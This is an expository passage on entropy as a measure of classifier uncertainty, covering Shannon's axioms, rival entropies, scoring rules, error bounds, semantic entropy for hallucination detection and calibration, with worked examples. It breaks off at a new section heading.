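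Six equally likely tickets in a hat can represent the unequal probabilities in Shannon's example. Three tickets stand for the first outcome, two for the second and one for the third. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. The draw can also be split into two stages, first the outcome and then the particular ticket. The second stage has an uncertainty of log₂ 3 with probability 1/2, log₂ 2 with probability 1/3, and zero with probability 1/6, which averages 1.126 bits. By the staging rule, the first stage has the remaining uncertainty, 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459 bits.

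Suppose there are N equally likely tickets, of which n_k correspond to outcome k, so that p_k = n_k/N. The uncertainty about which ticket is drawn is log N, and learning the outcome leaves an average uncertainty of Σ p_k log n_k. The difference, log N − Σ p_k log n_k = −Σ p_k log p_k, is the uncertainty about the outcome. This argument covers all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the formula to irrational ones.

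Shannon called the theorem "in no way necessary" for his theory. He thought the real justification for his definition of entropy lay in its implications, above all his results on coding.

### Weaker requirements and rival entropies

The continuity and growth requirements are both hard to dispute. Continuity excludes, for instance, the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which jumps from log 2 to log 3 as soon as a third label receives any probability. The proof does not need most of the growth requirement. *Shannon's entropy and Its Generalizations towards Statistics, Reliability and Information Science* (Nanda and Chowdhury, 2019) gives a later set of postulates, credited there to Feinstein, from which Shannon's formula still follows: the order of the outcomes does not affect H, H is continuous for two outcomes, a fair coin has an H of 1, and the staging rule holds. The formula therefore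 depends almost entirely on the staging rule.

One reason to accept the staging rule is that uncertainty should not depend on how a draw is described. This reason supports only the weaker condition that H depend on the final probabilities alone, which one minus the confidence also meets. The staging rule also requires the uncertainties of the stages to add up, each weighted by the probability of reaching that stage.

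An example from Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, helps show the effect of this weighting. Someone's keys are in a coat pocket with probability 0.9, and otherwise in one of 100 equally likely places. The entropy is 1.13 bits, and it rises to 6.64 bits if the pocket turns out to be empty. The staging rule multiplies those 6.64 bits by 0.1, the probability that the pocket is empty, and adds the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the keys are in the pocket, so the total is 0.47 + 0.1 × 6.64 = 1.13. A person who dreads searching a hundred places could reasonably give the larger uncertainty more weight, and the ordinary idea of uncertainty allows this.

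Uffink argued in 1990 that the staging rule is not a natural requirement. A weaker requirement is that making two probabilities more equal must never reduce the measured uncertainty. For example, moving 0.05 from gazelle, at 0.70, to impala, at 0.20, must not reduce it. Shannon entropy meets this requirement, but so do one minus the confidence and one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

Two well-known families of entropies come from changing the staging rule. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi kept only a special case of it, that the uncertainties of two independent experiments add up. This condition admits the Rényi entropies, one for each positive number α other than 1:

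R_α(p) = log(Σ p_k^α) / (1 − α)

Havrda and Charvát, in 1967, kept the stages but changed the weight of a later choice from its probability to that probability raised to the power α. The result, apart from a constant factor, is

T_α(p) = (1 − Σ p_k^α) / (α − 1)

Physicists call this Tsallis entropy, after Constantino Tsallis, who reintroduced it in 1988. With α = 2, it is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For Shannon's example, that is 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36) = 0.611. The ordinary staging rule does not give this value, since 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.444 = 0.722. Squaring the weight does, since 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.444 = 0.611.

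Both formulas depend on the probabilities only through Σ p_k^α, so for a given α they always rank distributions in the same order. Both converge to Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. The parameter α determines how much improbable labels affect the result. When α is near zero, Rényi entropy depends mainly on how many labels have nonzero probability. When α is very large, it depends almost entirely on the probability of the most probable label, so it ranks distributions by their confidence.

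Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, made a related criticism of choosing probabilities by maximizing Shannon entropy. Several authors had tried to prove that this was the only consistent way to reason from partial information. Uffink found that their proofs were flawed or needed unreasonably strong assumptions, and that maximizing a Rényi entropy also met the reasonable part of their requirements.

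Other axioms also lead to Shannon's formula, but they too include a strong assumption. Chakrabarti and Chakrabarty, in *Shannon Entropy*, derive it by assuming that independent uncertainties add up and that H is a sum of one term per outcome, each computed with the same concave function. Rényi entropy is not such a sum, because it takes the logarithm of a sum. Tsallis entropy does not add up for independent uncertainties. With α = 2, one fair coin has an entropy of 0.5, and two independent fair coins have 0.75 instead of 1.

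Whether uncertainties should add depends on what the measure is used for. Two unrelated files take up as much disk space together as they do separately, so a measure of storage should be additive. Probabilities of error don't add in this way, since someone who guesses two fair coin tosses has a 0.5 chance of getting each one wrong and a 0.75 chance of making at least one mistake. The axioms therefore suit Shannon's problem, the storage and transmission of messages, better than they suit uncertainty in general.

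### The number of yes-no questions

Suppose that a wildlife classifier has four labels, with probabilities of 1/2 for gazelle, 1/4 for impala, 1/8 for dik-dik and 1/8 for zebra. An expert knows the species but will answer only yes or no. A good strategy is to ask about the most probable label first:

| Label | Probability | Answers to "Gazelle?", "Impala?", "Dik-dik?" | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
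| Gazelle | 1/2 | Yes | 1 |
| Impala | 1/4 | No, yes | 2 |
| Dik-dik | 1/8 | No, no, yes | 3 |
| Zebra | 1/8 | No, no, no | 3 |

The average number of questions is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75, and the entropy is also 1.75 bits. Starting with "Is it a gazelle or an impala?" and then separating the remaining two would always take two questions. If 0 stands for yes and 1 for no, the answers form the binary codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, which Shannon used for four letters with these probabilities.

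No strategy can average fewer questions than the entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain this in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* with the Kraft inequality. Half of all sequences of answers begin with "yes", a quarter begin with "no, yes", and so on. A label that takes l questions therefore uses a share 2^(−l) of the sequences. Two labels cannot use the same sequence, so the shares add up to at most 1. In the table they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

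Now let r_k be the share used by label k. The number of questions for that label is −log₂ r_k, and the average number is

−Σ p_k log₂ r_k

If someone reports probabilities r when the true probabilities are p, their expected log loss in bits is at least the Shannon entropy H(p), by Gibbs' inequality. A strategy for identifying the label with yes-or-no questions is in effect a probability forecast, and the best strategy asks l questions to identify a label whose probability is 2^(−l).

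Most probabilities are not powers of 1/2, so the average number of questions needed for a single input usually exceeds the entropy. For the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the entropy is 1.157 bits, but the best strategy takes 1.3 questions on average. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the best average never exceeds the entropy by more than 1. Asking about several inputs at once reduces the gap. For two independent photographs with this distribution, the best strategy takes an average of 2.33 questions per pair, or 1.165 per photograph. With N photographs at a time, the gap per photograph is at most 1/N.

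The difference is large for confident predictions. The distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.16 bits, yet identifying one animal takes at least one question. A long series of such animals would need about 16 questions per hundred animals, so the entropy can't be read literally as the number of questions needed for one photograph.

The coding argument also assumes that the average number of questions is the right quantity to minimize. If effort instead grows exponentially with the number of questions, for instance because each question takes twice as long as the one before, a Rényi entropy with α below 1 replaces Shannon's as the limit, as L. L. Campbell showed in 1965. The argument further assumes that the questioner knows the true probabilities. If all four species in the table were equally common, the strategy would take 2.25 questions on average instead of 1.75, and the best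 strategy would take 2.

Within these limits the result is exact, and it matters directly to people who compress data or pay an expert for each answer. Most users of a classifier instead act on its prediction and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

### The lowest expected loss

The third argument is that Shannon entropy is the lowest expected log loss achievable by anyone who knows only the input, whatever their model or computing power. Suppose that someone knows the true class probabilities q and may report any distribution r. Their expected log loss is H(q) + KL(q‖r), as shown earlier. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when r = q, which leaves H(q). Unlike the count of questions, this interpretation holds for a single input without rounding.

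In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) use the same construction for any proper loss. The expected loss from reporting the true probabilities is the entropy for that loss, and the extra expected loss from reporting any other probabilities is the divergence.

For the Brier score, suppose again that the report is r. If label k occurs, the score is Σ_j r_j² − 2r_k + 1. Averaging over the labels with weights q_k gives

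1 + Σ r_k² − 2 Σ q_k r_k = (1 − Σ q_k²) + Σ (r_k − q_k)²

The last sum is the squared distance between the reported distribution r and the true distribution q. It is zero when r = q, so the entropy of the Brier score is 1 − Σ q_k². This is also the probability that two labels drawn independently from q differ.

Under zero-one loss, only the top label of the reported distribution matters, and the expected loss is one minus that label's true probability. Choosing the most probable label minimizes the expected loss, at one minus the largest probability in q. If q is the predictive distribution itself, this minimum is one minus the confidence.

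These entropies can disagree about which of two inputs is more uncertain. In the next table, the first photograph certainly shows either a gazelle or an impala. The second probably shows a gazelle but could be either of the other two species.

| Loss | Its entropy | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | −Σ q_k log₂ q_k | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ q_k² | 0.50 | 0.465 |
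| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest q_k | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The second photograph is more uncertain by Shannon entropy, because three species remain possible. The other two measures give the first photograph higher uncertainty, and a person who names its most probable species will be wrong more often than with the second.

Conversely, any concave function of the probabilities is the entropy of some proper loss. (A function is concave if its value for a mixture of two distributions is never below the corresponding average of its values for the two.) Choosing such an entropy therefore means choosing a loss. Shannon entropy is the right summary if log loss is the right loss. For someone who always acts on the top label and counts every mistake equally, the right summary is one minus the confidence.

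Engineers usually train classifiers with log loss, so the entropy of a prediction is on the same scale as the training loss. This is a practical reason to prefer log loss, but it is only a convenience, because the loss that works best in training may not be the one a user cares about.

### Whether log loss is special

A more principled argument for log loss is that, for three or more classes, it is the only smooth proper loss that depends solely on the probability given to the label that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo proved this in 1979. Statisticians call a loss that depends only on this probability local. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) restates the theorem. The theorem allows log loss to be changed only by multiplying it by a positive constant or by adding a constant for each label that doesn't depend on the reported probabilities.

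A short argument shows why. Suppose that the loss is f(p_k) when label k occurs, where f is a smooth function with slope f′. Let a forecaster who has reported the true probabilities q move a tiny amount of probability ε from label 1 to label 2. The expected loss changes by about

ε × (q_2 f′(q_2) − q_1 f′(q_1))

If this were not zero, moving probability in one direction or the other would reduce the expected loss, and the true report would not be the best one. So q f′(q) must have the same value for both labels. With three or more classes, q_1 and q_2 can be any two positive numbers whose sum is below 1, because the remaining labels take up the rest. So t f′(t) is the same constant for every probability t. The slope f′(t) is then proportional to 1/t, which means f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. The multiplier must be negative so that a higher probability for the correct label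 reduces the loss.

The argument fails with two classes, because q_2 is always 1 − q_1 and the condition compares only such pairs. The Brier score is then also local. If label 1 occurs, the score is 2(1 − p_1)², which depends only on p_1.

*Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) quotes Bernardo's reason for requiring a loss to be local, which he gave for forecasts of a continuous quantity. Judges of a scientist's conclusions should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". For class labels, this means that the probabilities given to labels that did not occur should not affect the score. If the first label occurs, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same log loss, but their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.06. The second forecaster gets a better Brier score only because of how the remaining 0.2 is divided between the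 two wrong labels, which is hard to defend if the aim is to judge how well each forecaster predicted what happened.

A non-local loss is easier to defend when mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a photograph shows a gazelle. One classifier divides its probability equally between gazelle and impala, and another divides it equally between gazelle and zebra. Every local loss gives them the same score. A ranger who considers confusion with zebra the worse mistake needs a loss that also depends on the probabilities of the wrong labels. The Brier score would not help, because it is also the same for both classifiers.

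The uniqueness result also depends on a strict reading of "local". Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, describe a large class of other proper losses for continuous quantities, which depend on the predicted density at the outcome and on how it changes nearby. For class labels, if the loss may similarly depend on the probabilities of chosen neighbours of the correct label, such as species that look alike, log loss is no longer the only candidate. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), these broader local losses for continuous quantities can be computed even when the density is known only up to a constant factor, whereas log loss needs the exact density.

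A further objection concerns rare labels. The logarithm has no lower limit near zero, so log loss depends heavily on the ratio between a small reported probability and the true one. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.001 and a model reports 0.00001. The avoidable part of the expected log loss is 0.0036 nats, slightly more than the 0.0032 nats for reporting 0.46 when the truth is 0.50. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the disease error is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the other error. Log loss is the better choice if somebody will act on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, as a screening programme for a fatal disease might. Otherwise, both log loss and Shannon entropy give improbable labels too much weight.

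## What entropy leaves out about errors, costs and meanings

Suppose now that a classifier's probabilities are exactly right for every input, so that p(x) = q(x). Any shortcoming that remains belongs to entropy itself. Take two photographs that could show a gazelle, an impala, a dik-dik or a zebra, with these distributions:

- A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)
- B = (0.8, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067), where each small probability is one fifteenth

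| Quantity | A | B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | 1.00 | 1.04 | B |
| Probability that the top label is wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| Probability that the top-2 list misses the true label | 0 | 0.13 | B |
| Average number of guesses until one is right | 1.5 | 1.4 | A |
| Labels in the smallest set with at least 95% of the probability | 2 | 4 | B |

The entropies are almost equal, but someone who has to name one species is two and a half times as likely to be wrong with A as with B. For someone who wants a short list, two labels always include the right species for A, while even three labels miss it 6.7% of the time for B. The rows therefore don't all rank the two photographs in the same order.

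### How tightly entropy limits the error rate

Entropy does restrict the error rate, and the staging rule from Shannon's axioms shows by how much. Let ε be the probability that the top label is wrong, which is one minus the confidence. Split the uncertainty into two stages. The first stage settles whether the top label is right, and its entropy is h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The second is necessary only if the top label is wrong, and it settles which of the other K − 1 labels is right. Its entropy is at most log₂(K − 1), so

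H(p) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

This is Fano's inequality for a single distribution. Its two sides are equal when the other labels are equally probable, as in B, where 0.722 + 0.2 × 1.585 = 1.039. A high entropy therefore implies some minimum error rate.

For a given confidence, entropy also has a lower limit, reached when the remaining probability is on as few labels as possible, none of them above the top one. With a confidence of 0.5 or more, one other label can take all the rest, so H(p) ≥ h(ε). With a confidence of 0.41, the lowest-entropy distribution is (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), at 1.5 bits. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations between entropy and error probability*, presented this bound as the counterpart to Fano's and showed that neither can be improved. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, trace it to earlier work by Kovalevsky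 and by Tebbe and Dwyer.

Solving the two bounds for ε gives the possible error rates at each entropy:

| Entropy in bits | Lowest error, 4 labels | Lowest error, 1,000 labels | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

So with four labels, a distribution with an entropy of 1 bit can have any error rate from 0.19 to 0.50. A has the highest error rate in this range, and a distribution slightly more concentrated than B has the lowest. The range is much narrower at 0.5 bits, where entropy is a fairly good guide to the error rate. With a thousand labels, the range is wide at every entropy above 0.5 bits in the table.

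These figures are for one input. The average entropy of a test set limits its error rate less tightly. If half the inputs are like A and the other half are certain, the average entropy is 0.5 bits and the error rate is 25%, more than twice the 11% limit for a single input with that entropy. Sason and Verdú quote a rule for averages that the error rate is at most half the entropy in bits. The error rate in this example equals that maximum.

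Fano's inequality also has a version for lists of L labels. When the entropy is log₂ L or less, this version sets no minimum above zero on how often the list misses the true label. At 1 bit, a top-2 list might never miss it, as with A, or might miss it up to 13% of the time if there are four labels.

### Entropy or confidence for spotting wrong predictions

Engineers often use an uncertainty score to decide which predictions to send to a person. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of photographs like A and like B, and an expert has time to check half of them. If engineers rank the photographs by entropy, the expert gets the B photographs, and the classifier is wrong on 50% of those it keeps. Ranking by confidence gives the expert the A photographs instead, which lowers the classifier's error rate on the rest to 20%.

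When the probabilities are right, no ranking beats confidence for choosing which inputs to reject to reduce errors, because one minus the confidence is the probability of a mistake. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved the general result in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*: rejecting the inputs with the highest expected loss first minimizes the average loss at every rejection rate. The score to rank by is therefore the entropy of whichever loss matters. With only two labels, Shannon entropy and confidence rank all inputs identically.

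Real classifiers have imperfect probabilities, so the theorem does not guarantee that confidence will win in practice. Hofman and colleagues tested it with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicted the type of forest cover from map data. They rejected the most uncertain predictions, measured the average loss on the rest, and averaged the result over all rejection rates. Lower figures are better:

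| Loss that counts | Reject by Shannon entropy | Reject by Brier entropy | Reject by one minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Brier score | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Log loss | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |

When scored on mistakes, rejecting by confidence gave a 13% lower (better) score than rejecting by entropy, a difference several times the variation between runs. Entropy did better on log loss, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about as large as the variation between runs. These results come from one model on one dataset, though a second dataset, of poker hands, showed the same pattern.

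The gain from changing the formula also depends on which model makes the prediction. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained sets of ten image networks and measured accuracy on the most certain predictions, averaged over shares from half to all of the test images. When one network made the predictions, ranking them by its own entropy gave 87.5%, and ranking them by the entropy of the ten networks' average prediction gave 88.1%. Most of the gain over the 79.7% baseline therefore came from using a reasonable score at all. Their main experiments compared only measures related to log loss, so they don't show how well ranking by confidence would have worked.

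*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found confidence better for rejecting wrong predictions, this time compared with mutual information, an entropy-based measure of how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Confidence is the better default for catching mistakes in the top label.

### The effective number of classes

An entropy in bits is hard to picture, so people often convert it into an effective number of labels, 2^H (or e^H if the entropy is in nats). For a uniform distribution over N labels, this number is N. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an "effective number of species". Distribution A has 2 effective labels and B has 2.05.

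The conversion has an exact meaning for long series. If N photographs all have distribution B, there are 4^N possible sequences of species, but almost all the probability is on about 2^(1.04N) of them, as many as 2.05 equally probable labels per photograph would produce. For a single photograph the guarantee is weaker. Sason and Verdú note that the error rate cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, where n is the effective number. This is the error rate of guessing among n equally probable labels. For B the limit is 0.51, but the actual error rate is 0.20.

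The effective number of labels, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits, can be much smaller than the number of labels a list needs to reliably include the true one. Suppose a calibrated classifier with 1,000 labels gives one label a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 999. The entropy is 1.47 bits, or about 2.8 effective labels. Yet a list of the three most probable labels contains the true one only 90.02% of the time, compared with 90% for the top label alone, and reaching 95% takes a list of 501 labels.

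Other entropies give other effective numbers. Schweighofer and colleagues list several members of the Rényi family, each of which can be converted in the same way:

| Rényi order α | Effective labels for A | Effective labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts every possible label) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 2 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 |
| Infinity (depends only on the confidence) | 2 | 1.25 |

For A, every order gives 2, because the possible labels are equally probable. For B, the result ranges from 1.25 to 4, depending on the order, and there is no special reason to treat Shannon's 2.05 as the number of labels worth considering.

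### What the mistakes cost

Swapping the labels of A or B would not change its entropy, its confidence or any of its Rényi entropies, so none of these measures can reflect that some mistakes are worse than others.

Two patients have a fever and a headache. A classifier gives the first a probability of 0.9 for influenza and 0.1 for bacterial meningitis, which can kill within a day. It gives the second 0.9 for influenza and 0.1 for a common cold. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.469 bits, even though the first patient needs urgent treatment and the second can go home.

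Suppose the cost of sending home a patient with meningitis is 100 units and the cost of treating someone who doesn't have it is 1 unit. For the first patient, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for going home and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for treatment. For the second, it is 0 for going home and 1 for treatment. A doctor should therefore treat whenever the probability of meningitis exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If the only alternative is influenza, the entropy at that threshold is just 0.08 bits.

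A hospital that referred patients to a specialist only when the entropy exceeded 0.5 bits would send the first two patients home. It would refer a third patient, who was equally likely to have influenza or a cold (distribution A, with 1 bit of entropy), even though no decision depended on which one it was.

The remedy is to compute the expected cost of each action from the full distribution and choose the one with the lowest. That minimum is itself an entropy in the broader sense, the one that matches the hospital's losses. It is 0.9 for the first patient and zero for the other two. But someone must put figures on the costs, which may be harder than training the classifier. Hofman and colleagues treat all mistakes alike in their experiments and leave problems with unequal costs to future work.

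### Different labels with the same meaning

Some confusions are harmless because the labels mean the same thing. If the two labels in A were "sofa" and "couch", the entropy would still be 1 bit, although nobody would be in doubt about the object. A designer can merge such labels in a fixed list, but a language model, which writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, has no fixed list of answers and can express almost any answer in many ways.

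Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or "Paris, France", each with probability 0.25. The entropy over wordings is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits if the model named four different cities with equal probability. The staging rule separates the two cases, because one can regard the choice of an answer as a choice of meaning followed by a choice of words:

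entropy over wordings = entropy over meanings + average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed

All 2 bits come from the wording in the first case and from the meaning in the second. Only the entropy over meanings indicates whether the model's probability is concentrated on one answer.

### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023 to estimate the entropy over meanings, and called it semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, sets out a simple version. Take the question of when a certain bridge opened:

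1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Suppose it gives ten answers, all worded differently.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one statement follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other. Here six answers mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1933.
3. Use each group's share of the answers as the probability of that meaning, which gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
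4. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is 1.30 bits.

The entropy over the ten wordings is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so 2.03 bits of it came from differences in wording alone.

The method takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it always needs several answers, whereas the entropy over the next token is available from one. A small sample can also miss an alternative. If the model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten samples will leave it out with probability 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, and the estimated entropy may be zero when the true entropy is not.

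Grouping the answers also involves a choice. "In 1932" implies "in the early 1930s", but not vice versa, so step 2 puts these compatible answers in separate groups. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. A different cut-off could give a different entropy for the same answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes an alternative that gives each pair of answers a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no decision.

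*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to test single claims. The experimenters drew 25 answers from the model, sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy of the three shares. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a claim that every answer contradicts receives the lowest possible warning score.

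*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than token-level confidence in the 2024 experiments, in both short and long answers. This supports the idea that differences in wording hide useful information. But low semantic entropy does not mean that an answer is true, because the shares in step 3 estimate how often the model will write each answer, which need not be the probability that the answer is correct. A model that has learned the wrong year for the bridge may repeat it in all ten answers, which makes the semantic entropy zero.

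*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different score for such failures, based on a formula from physics. It compares this score with semantic entropy by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Where semantic entropy was low, the new score improved AUROC by more than 13% on average. When all the sampled answers to each question agree, semantic entropy is zero for every question, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. An improvement of about 13% from that level would still leave a weak detector.

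## What calibration adds to an entropy value

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the labels that occur. But if a classifier is fully calibrated, the entropy of a prediction equals the average log loss over all inputs that receive that prediction, so someone who sees only the output knows what loss to expect.

### Entropy as a forecast of the loss

Take all the inputs that receive the same predictive distribution p. A fraction c_k of them belong to class k, and each of those has a log loss of −log p_k. Their average log loss is

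−Σ c_k log p_k = −Σ c_k log c_k + Σ c_k log(c_k / p_k) = H(c) + KL(c‖p)

This is the earlier identity for a single input, with the observed frequencies c in place of the true class probabilities q. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the corresponding identity for every proper loss, using that loss's own entropy and divergence.

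Under full calibration, c = p, so the KL divergence is zero and the average log loss is H(p). The loss on a single input can differ considerably from this average. If a calibrated classifier reports (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the entropy is 0.82 nats, but 70% of the inputs that receive this prediction have a loss of 0.36 and the other 30% have a loss of 1.90.

Now suppose the classifier is overconfident. It reports (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for 1,000 photographs, which show 700 gazelles, 150 impalas and 150 dik-diks:

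| Quantity | Formula | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reported entropy | H(p) | 0.39 |
| Entropy of the observed frequencies | H(c) | 0.82 |
| Extra loss from miscalibration | KL(c‖p) | 0.15 |
| Average log loss | H(c) + KL(c‖p) | 0.97 |

The average loss is about two and a half times the reported entropy. Of the difference of 0.58 nats, only 0.15 is loss that recalibration could remove. The best that any recalibration method can do, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note, is to replace p with c. That would lower the loss from 0.97 to 0.82 and raise the reported entropy from 0.39 to 0.82. Most of the gap would therefore close because the classifier admitted to more uncertainty, and less of it because the predictions improved. (A better classifier might still get below 0.82, if the photographs in the group differ in their true class probabilities.)

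Temperature scaling can make this repair exactly. Dividing the scores by T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1. The gazelle's predicted probability is 18 times that of each other species, but it should be 0.7/0.15 = 4.67 times. The temperature that turns 18 into 4.67 is ln 18 / ln 4.67 = 1.88. A single temperature is enough here only because the impala and the dik-dik have equal predicted probabilities and occur equally often.

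### Calibrated confidence is not enough

Suppose the model predicts (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) for another group of photographs, and the observed frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The confidence of 0.6 matches the observed frequency of the top class, but the average log loss is 1.42 nats, almost twice the reported entropy of 0.72 nats. Most of the loss comes from the dik-diks, which make up a fifth of the photographs but have a predicted probability of 0.01, so the log loss on each is 4.61 nats.

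For this group, a fitted temperature of about 4.7 gives the lowest log loss. The prediction becomes (0.43, 0.39, 0.18), and its entropy and the average log loss are both 1.04 nats. But the fit lowered the only correct probability to 0.43, for a species that occurs 60% of the time, and the impala's probability is still nearly twice its frequency.

The agreement is no accident. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that it always happens on the data used to fit the temperature. Write β for 1/T and z_k for the score of class k. If the label is y, the log loss is

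log Σ_j exp(βz_j) − βz_y

The entropy has the same form as the loss, but with z_y replaced by z̄, the average of the scores weighted by the predicted probabilities. The loss therefore exceeds the entropy by β(z̄ − z_y), which is β times the slope of the loss with respect to β. At the best temperature the average slope is zero, so the average loss equals the average entropy.

The loss is a convex function of β, which makes the minimum easy to find. But if the classifier gets every held-out input right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero and the predictions approach complete certainty. This can easily happen by luck with a small held-out set, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple precaution.

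*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) derives temperature scaling from entropy maximization in an appendix. Among all ways of assigning class distributions to the held-out inputs, temperature scaling gives the highest total entropy, subject to one constraint. The average of z_y, the true class's logit, must equal the average of z̄, the expected logit under the assigned distribution. The resulting probabilities are therefore no more certain overall than this constraint requires.

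Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative to fitting by log loss, a 2023 method by Clarté and colleagues that chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. For the group above, that method would leave the temperature at 1, since the average confidence of 0.6 already equals the accuracy. A single temperature can match entropy to loss or confidence to accuracy, but generally not both.

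### The exact condition for a match

For one input with label Y, the log loss minus the entropy is

Σ_k (1[Y = k] − p_k)(−log p_k)

where 1[Y = k] is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Average entropy matches average log loss exactly when the mean of this sum over all inputs is zero. Full calibration guarantees that, because among inputs with the same p the indicator averages c_k, which equals p_k. The reverse doesn't hold, since errors in different groups can cancel. In the next example the two predictions are equally common:

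| Reported distribution | Top label correct | Entropy (nats) | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 70% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 90% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Entropy and loss both average 0.64 over the whole test set. The classifier also satisfies confidence calibration, since it is right 80% of the time overall. But a user who compares two photographs by entropy will think them equally uncertain, even though one comes from a group with twice the average loss of the other's group.

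Gopalan and colleagues use a general framework in which matching average entropy to average log loss is a weaker condition than full calibration. They multiply each error, 1[Y = k] − p_k, by a weight that depends on the prediction, and require the average to be near zero. Full calibration requires this for every possible weight function, whereas matching entropy to loss requires it only for −log p_k. This single average is easy to estimate, even with many classes, and an engineer can compare average entropy with average log loss in a few lines of code. A clear difference proves that the classifier is miscalibrated, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is calibrated.

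If a classifier gives each of K labels the probability 1/K, its log loss and entropy are both log K whichever label occurs, so their agreement is not evidence of calibration. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call such predictions blind spots. With two labels, coded 0 and 1, and p as the predicted probability of label 1, they write the loss minus the entropy as (y − p)H′(p), where y is the label that occurs and H′ is the slope of the entropy curve. For log loss, that slope is zero at p = 0.5 and about −2.2 at p = 0.9. If label 1 occurs 10 percentage points less often than predicted, the average loss exceeds the entropy by about 0.22 nats at p = 0.9 but equals it at p = 0.5.

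Gollakota and colleagues treat the entropy H(p) as the classifier's forecast of its own loss and ask when a second model could forecast the loss better. If the classifier is calibrated, H(p) is the average loss among inputs with prediction p, and no forecast based on p alone can have a lower mean squared error. If a second model using only p does better, the classifier is therefore miscalibrated. They tested a version of this on records of credit defaults and bank marketing, with second models that also received the input. The second models' advantage grew with the calibration error of the worst-calibrated subgroup, such as people with a certain job or level of education. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated. The experiments used squared error as the loss, so they tested the entropy p(1 − p) rather than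 Shannon entropy.

### Entropy calibration of language models

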